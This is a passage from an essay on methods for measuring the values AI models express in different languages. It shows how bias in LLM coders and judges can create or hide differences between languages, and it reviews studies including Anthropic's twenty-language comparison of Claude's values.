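A simpler method is to subtract each language's average score from every score in that language. This is safe on parallel texts, because the same content should get the same average in every language.

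When a model replies freely in each language, the values it expresses may really differ. If Hindi replies average 3.4 for deference and English replies average 3.0, subtracting each language's average from its scores sets both averages to zero. This removes the coder's bias, but it also removes any real difference between the languages, which is what the study set out to measure.

Researchers can instead measure the shift on parallel texts and subtract only that from the scores of the free replies. If the coder scores Hindi versions of the same texts 0.3 points higher, 0.1 of the 0.4-point gap remains. This works only if the coder treats translated and original Hindi alike, so native speakers should also score some of the free replies.

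### What a study should report

The review of multilingual judges and Fiedler's paper both include reporting checklists. Adapted to values, they suggest that a study should report:

- the exact coder version, instructions, codebook and text language, along with any other routes the researchers tried;
- how they chose the replies for native speakers to check, and how many there were in each language;
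- who the native speakers were, including their country or dialect and relevant expertise, and whether they saw the coder's labels or a translation;
- how often the native speakers agreed on each value in each language before they settled their differences;
- the coder's hit rate and false-positive rate for each value in each language, with intervals and the counts behind them;
- the raw and corrected shares, the correction method, and an interval that includes the uncertainty in the reference codes;
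- the gap between languages on every route, and which languages change places;
- any language or value that native speakers did not check, with its figures marked as unvalidated.

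## Reading published findings: Claude's values in twenty languages and similar studies

Published studies seldom report everything on such a list, so readers often have to judge from partial information whether a difference between languages comes from the model being tested or from the coder. Anthropic's comparison of Claude's values in twenty languages, published on 13 July 2026, is a useful example. Its sample is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation for all but the smallest differences, so the coder is the main source of doubt.

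### What Anthropic measured

The team started from the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues had found in Claude's replies and merged similar ones by hand, which left 339. It then sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, with roughly 5,000 for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under test, marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in every conversation.

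The team then looked for values that tend to appear together and used them to build four axes. On one axis, for example, a conversation moves toward warmth if Claude's replies have labels such as "encouragement" and "positive framing", and toward rigor if they have labels such as "accuracy" and "transparency". The table shows the languages Anthropic places furthest toward each end.

| Axis | Furthest toward the first end | Furthest toward the second end |
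|---|---|---|
| Warmth vs. rigor | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Candor vs. execution | Dutch | Indonesian |
| Deference vs. caution | Arabic | English |
| Depth vs. brevity | English | Arabic |

Languages differed more on the first two axes than on the last two. Anthropic plots the languages' positions but describes them in the text only by direction and order. For the models, it also gives the size of each difference in standard deviations of the conversations' scores (σ). Sonnet 4.6 leaned 0.17σ toward warmth and Opus 4.6 0.10σ toward rigor. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation would be warmer than a random Opus 4.6 one about 58% of the time.

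A user would not notice a difference of that size in a single chat, but the study can detect much smaller ones. Each language has about 15,500 conversations, so the 95% margin of error for the gap between two languages is about 0.02σ.

The four axes together capture about 15% of the variation in the labels that remains after controls for the task, the topic and the user's own values. Most of that variation lies outside the axes, so Claude could express much more family loyalty in one language than in another without moving far on any of them. The 15% figure does not measure how much of the variation language explains.

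### How small errors become a large shift

An axis combines many labels, so slight biases in the labels can add up. Suppose a warmth score counts how many of ten warm values a reply expresses. Each value appears in 20% of replies, and any two labels have a correlation of 0.2. The average score is then 2, with a standard deviation of about 2.1.

If the coder wrongly adds each label to 5% of the Hindi replies that lack it, the share of replies with each label rises from 20% to 24%, which a reviewer reading a few dozen replies would probably miss. But the average score rises by 0.4, or 0.19σ, slightly more than Sonnet 4.6's lean toward warmth.

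Because the axis sets warmth against rigor, the same errors would make the Hindi replies look less rigorous, even if the coder labelled rigor perfectly. Anthropic gives the example of a business plan that one person shows Claude in Hindi and another in Russian, and suggests that the feedback could leave them with different views of how good the plan is. That is likely if the Hindi replies leave out criticism, but less so if they only add kind words to the same criticism. To tell these cases apart, readers need each language's share of replies labelled warm and its share labelled rigorous.

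The axes also differ in how much their two ends exclude each other. The Decoder notes that more warmth tended to come with less rigor, and more deference with less caution, but candor and execution could appear in the same conversation, as could depth and brevity. Claude's lean toward execution in Indonesian therefore does not mean it admits fewer mistakes in Indonesian than in Dutch.

### A coder from the same family

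Sonnet 4.6 coded its own replies and scored as the warmest of the three models. A coder's bias toward its own style could produce this result. But every language has the same mix of models, so such a bias would distort the comparison between languages only if it were stronger in some languages than in others.

Anthropic could partly test for this with the labels it already has. If the gap in warmth between Hindi and English is much larger in Sonnet 4.6's replies than in those of the two Opus models, the coder's treatment of its own text is a possible cause. All three are Claude models, so this comparison would miss a bias they share. Anthropic would need a coder from another developer to detect that. To keep users' conversations private, it could run an open-weight model on its own computers.

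The controls have a similar weakness, since they rely on the same coder's labels.

Anthropic also points out that the models' profiles match the impressions of users and staff, and takes this as a sign that the method measures something real. The Decoder objects that agreement with Anthropic's own descriptions is not an independent check. The match is also imperfect. Opus 4.7 is described as leaning furthest toward rigor, but the sample drew equally on the three models, so their positions should add up to about zero. Since Sonnet 4.6 is at 0.17σ toward warmth and Opus 4.6 is at 0.10σ toward rigor, Opus 4.7 should be at about 0.07σ toward rigor, which is less than Opus 4.6. Impressions of how the models differ are also no evidence that the coder treats Hindi and English alike.

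### The 800 translated conversations

The most relevant safeguard was the parallel-text test on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. The Decoder mentions this test and a manual review of the labels, but gives no figures for how much the labels changed between versions of the same conversation. Without those figures, a reader can't compare the changes with the differences between languages in the main results.

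The number of conversations in each language also matters. Suppose the warmth scores of two versions of the same conversation correlate at 0.8. The 95% margin for a language's shift would be about 0.04σ if the coder read all 800 conversations in each language, and about 0.12σ if it read only 100. With 100, even a test that found no shift could not rule out one of 0.12σ, which would account for most of a gap as large as Sonnet 4.6's lean toward warmth.

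If enough conversations were translated into Hindi and Arabic and the coded warmth barely shifted, that would rule out the simplest error, that the coder finds warmth more readily in any text in those languages. The test would also reveal whether the coder mistakes respectful Hindi pronouns and verb forms for warmth, since a translator would normally use them.

The test would not cover courtesies that are absent from the English replies. Claude might open a reply in Hindi with *Aapka vichaar bahut achha hai* ("your idea is very good") before questioning the idea, or end one in Arabic by wishing the user success with God's help. A translation of an English reply would include such phrases only if the original did. Anthropic describes the warmth in Hindi and Arabic as polite language, humour and playfulness, and affirmation of the user's ideas and work. Conventional courtesies could explain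 much of the politeness and some of the affirmation, but they are a less obvious explanation for the humour.

To measure how much these phrases affect the coder's labels, native speakers could delete the conventional courtesies from a few hundred of Claude's Hindi replies, leave the advice unchanged and have the coder label both versions. Suppose the coder finds warmth in 40% of the original Hindi replies, 30% of the edited ones and 28% of the English ones. The courtesies would then account for 10 of the 12 percentage points between Hindi and English.

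Whether those ten points are an error depends on how the study defines warmth. If Hindi speakers expect such phrases from anyone with ordinary manners, a reply that includes them is no warmer to a Hindi reader than a plain reply is to an English reader. If the aim is to apply one standard to all languages, the extra praise counts as warmth. Anthropic acknowledges that conversational norms differ and that Claude may be responding to them, and leaves open how much of the variation is desirable.

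Eight languages are also fewer than half of the twenty. A result for Hindi would be a poor guide to how the coder reads Indonesian or Dutch, which are at opposite ends of the candor axis.

### Do generous judges explain the result?

When Zhou, Resck and colleagues tested judges on the same answers in different languages, Hindi and Arabic were also among the languages scored generously, while English was among those scored most strictly. The two findings may be connected. If Sonnet 4.6 applies a label on less evidence in Hindi, it will record more warmth there.

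But a coder that is lenient about everything would find more accuracy and transparency as well as more warmth. Because the axis subtracts one group of values from the other, this bias would largely cancel out. To produce Anthropic's result, Sonnet 4.6 would have to be especially lenient about warmth. That is possible, because a polite phrase makes it easy to justify a label for warmth but not one for rigor. But the earlier study is not evidence that Sonnet 4.6 has this bias, because it used other judges to score the quality of answers, and the shifts in their scores varied widely.

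The order of the languages also does not show whether the differences come from the judges or from Claude. The judges' scores tended to be higher in languages with less text on the web. Anthropic suggests that training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with more data. English and Russian have far more text on the web than Hindi and Arabic, so either the judges' scoring or Claude's training could put the two pairs at opposite ends.

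### Evidence that Claude really differs

Some of the behaviour Anthropic describes is hard to explain as misread courtesy. In English and Russian, Claude more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. A request for evidence is easier to recognise than a warm tone, and a coder that reads a language reasonably well should seldom report one that isn't there. These descriptions also came from the coder, but native speakers could check them quickly by counting how often Claude asks for evidence in Hindi and Russian replies to similar requests.

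The company also had earlier reasons to expect a difference. Evaluations in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, had shown that Claude's knowledge and its handling of sensitive requests vary by language. The training data differ across languages in both kind and amount. If professional writing makes up more of the data in one language, Claude may learn to write more formally in that language.

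*GYROval* (2026) gives a reason to expect only small effects. It presented eleven models with structured scenarios and recorded their choices, which leaves a coder little to interpret. In Russian, ten of the eleven moved towards emancipative values, such as personal autonomy, but the average shift was only 0.029 on the study's scale. None of the 22 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Ten of eleven moving the same way would be unusual if the models were independent and language had no effect, so this small shift may be real. An earlier study by the same team had found that changing the language mattered more than changing the model. *GYROval* attributes this mainly to the earlier study's use of attitude questions without a scenario to give them context.

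These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because a model can make the same choice in Russian and English and still phrase its advice more kindly in one of them. On this evidence, Claude's tone more likely than not differs between Hindi and Russian, but the coder may have made the difference look larger or smaller than it is. It would be most informative to have native speakers measure the coder's hit rates and false-positive rates for the main warmth and rigor labels, using Claude's replies in the four languages at the ends of the axis.

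### More traditional answers in Hindi

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) report a similar finding about Hindi in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the study behind Community Alignment, a large collection of people's preferences among chatbot replies. They gave 21 models 60 everyday prompts in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, then placed the replies on two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational ones, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy).

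In English, all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

GPT-4o coded each reply by comparing it with a balanced reply to the same prompt and deciding which was closer to a given value. Zhang and colleagues tested it on professionally translated replies that they had selected and labelled to represent the two ends of each dimension. Its accuracy was between 80% and 91% across the five languages and two dimensions. This check is better than those in many studies because it covers every language and uses the same content in each. But the test replies represented clear positions, and a model's own replies are often less clear.

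Even this range could produce a false shift. Suppose 90% of a model's replies are secular-rational in both English and Hindi, and the coder is right 91% of the time in English and 80% in Hindi, whichever value a reply expresses. The coder would report 83% in English and 74% in Hindi. Less accurate coding moves a lopsided result closer to 50%, which could also make the lean look weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese.

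However, errors of this kind cannot move a model past the midpoint between secular and traditional. If a model's Hindi replies are coded as mostly traditional, either they are mostly traditional or the coder tends to mistake secular Hindi replies for traditional ones. Distinguishing the two would require separate error rates for secular and traditional replies in Hindi.

Conventional phrases could cause such one-sided mistakes. Zhang and colleagues use the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss" to illustrate the difference between a spiritual reply and a secular one. Hindi speakers commonly say *Ishwar aapko shakti de* ("may God give you strength") to someone in mourning. A coder might treat the phrase as a religious position, while many Hindi speakers would hear ordinary sympathy. The shift would be much more convincing if Hindi speakers coded the models' own replies and still found it.

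### Answers that change with the language

In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) asked five small and medium-sized models 20 questions in six languages, on subjects such as health, business and education. The questions contained no cultural details. Command A, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, scored the untranslated replies from 1 to 5. Replies in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew consistently scored lower than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese.

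To check whether the judge was biased, Jain and Chopra translated some English replies into Hindi and some Hindi replies into English. The replies first written in English still scored higher. They conclude that the replies first written in Hindi were worse and that the language of a reply does not affect the judge's score.

The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second does not follow. Suppose the English replies deserve 4.4 and the Hindi ones 3.8, and the judge adds 0.2 to anything it reads in Hindi:

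| | Judge reads it in English | Judge reads it in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| First written in English | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| First written in Hindi | 3.8 | 4.0 |

Before translation, the replies written in English score 4.4 and the others score 4.0, a gap of 0.4. After translation, they score 4.6 and 3.8, a gap of 0.8. The replies written in English score higher both times despite the judge's bias. The average of the two gaps is the true difference, 0.6, and half the difference between them is the judge's bias, 0.2. This calculation works if translation doesn't lower the scores or lowers both sets equally.

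Anthropic could use the same two-way design for warmth, so that the coder would read original Hindi replies as well as translated ones. But the assumption of equal damage from translation would be harder to defend, because translating a Hindi reply into English can remove the courtesies whose effect is being studied.

Jain and Chopra also examined which culture the replies reflected. They translated every non-English reply into English, then had a judge assign each reply to English/Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish culture. Translating first was sensible because the judge could otherwise have relied on the language alone. For most replies, the judge chose the culture associated with the original language.

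But the judge had to pick one of the six cultures. Generic advice about sleep or savings has no obvious culture, so traces of translation could influence the judge's choice. Only the English replies had no such traces. Jain and Chopra could test this by translating English replies into Hindi and back. If the judge then called many of them Indian, translation would explain part of the result. Letting the judge answer "no particular culture" would also help.

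Their last experiment avoids the problem by using factual questions with known answers. They translated part of CulturalBench, a test of knowledge about customs around the world, and gave it to the Chinese model Qwen3-14B. Its accuracy on questions about a given country varied significantly with the language of the question. Adding random strings of characters to the questions lowered its accuracy, but the choice of string made no significant difference. So language affects what this model can recall about a culture. The experiment doesn't test whether language also affects the values in the model's advice, and answering that still depends on the judge.

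### Models that rated their own descriptions

In the studies described so far, one coder read the replies in every language. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, instead had each model code its own replies. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in each of the six official UN languages that the model supported. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description, attributed to "someone", and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. The model answered on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive".

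The results varied with both the prompt language and the developer's region. Models rated figures associated with human rights, equality and the environment relatively high when prompted in English, French and Spanish, and rated critics of China relatively low when prompted in Chinese. American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists higher than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did.

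These ratings depend on both what a model wrote and how it interpreted its own text, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an American model and a Chinese model each describe a Hong Kong activist. Each then rates both descriptions from 0 to 1, using translations where necessary. The American model rates its own description 0.70 and the Chinese model's 0.60. The Chinese model rates the American model's description 0.55 and its own 0.45. The published method would compare 0.70 with 0.45, a difference of 0.25. Of that, 0.10 comes from the descriptions and 0.15 from how differently the two models rate the same text.

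This may be acceptable for a study of ideology in a broad sense, since a model that reads neutral text as hostile also shows a slant. But someone who asks a chatbot about an activist sees only the description, and the study does not show how much of the difference would appear there.

Buyl and colleagues used GPT-4o to check only that each description was about the right person and that each rating was one of the five options. They also subtracted each language's average before comparing languages. This rules out a tendency to rate everyone higher in Arabic as an explanation for their results, but the results could still come from a tendency to misread descriptions of dissidents in particular.

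Another problem with comparing the languages is that each language's average comes from a different set of models. Only six of the 19 models answered in all six languages. The Chinese average covers nine models, including three from China that answered only in Chinese and English, and the Russian average likewise includes three from Russia. Some of the apparent effect of prompting in Chinese may therefore come from including Chinese models. Comparing the languages using only the six models that answered in all of them would avoid this problem.

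Later work also supports an effect of language on political slant. In *It's the humans, not the data*, Bladon (2026) traces geopolitical bias to post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text, and finds that the language of the prompt amplifies it. Buyl and colleagues' data are public, and the most useful check on them would be to have one fixed set of coders and a group of native speakers rate the same sample of descriptions, without telling the native speakers which model wrote each one. If the gap between American and Chinese models shrank sharply, much of the published difference would come from how the models read the descriptions.
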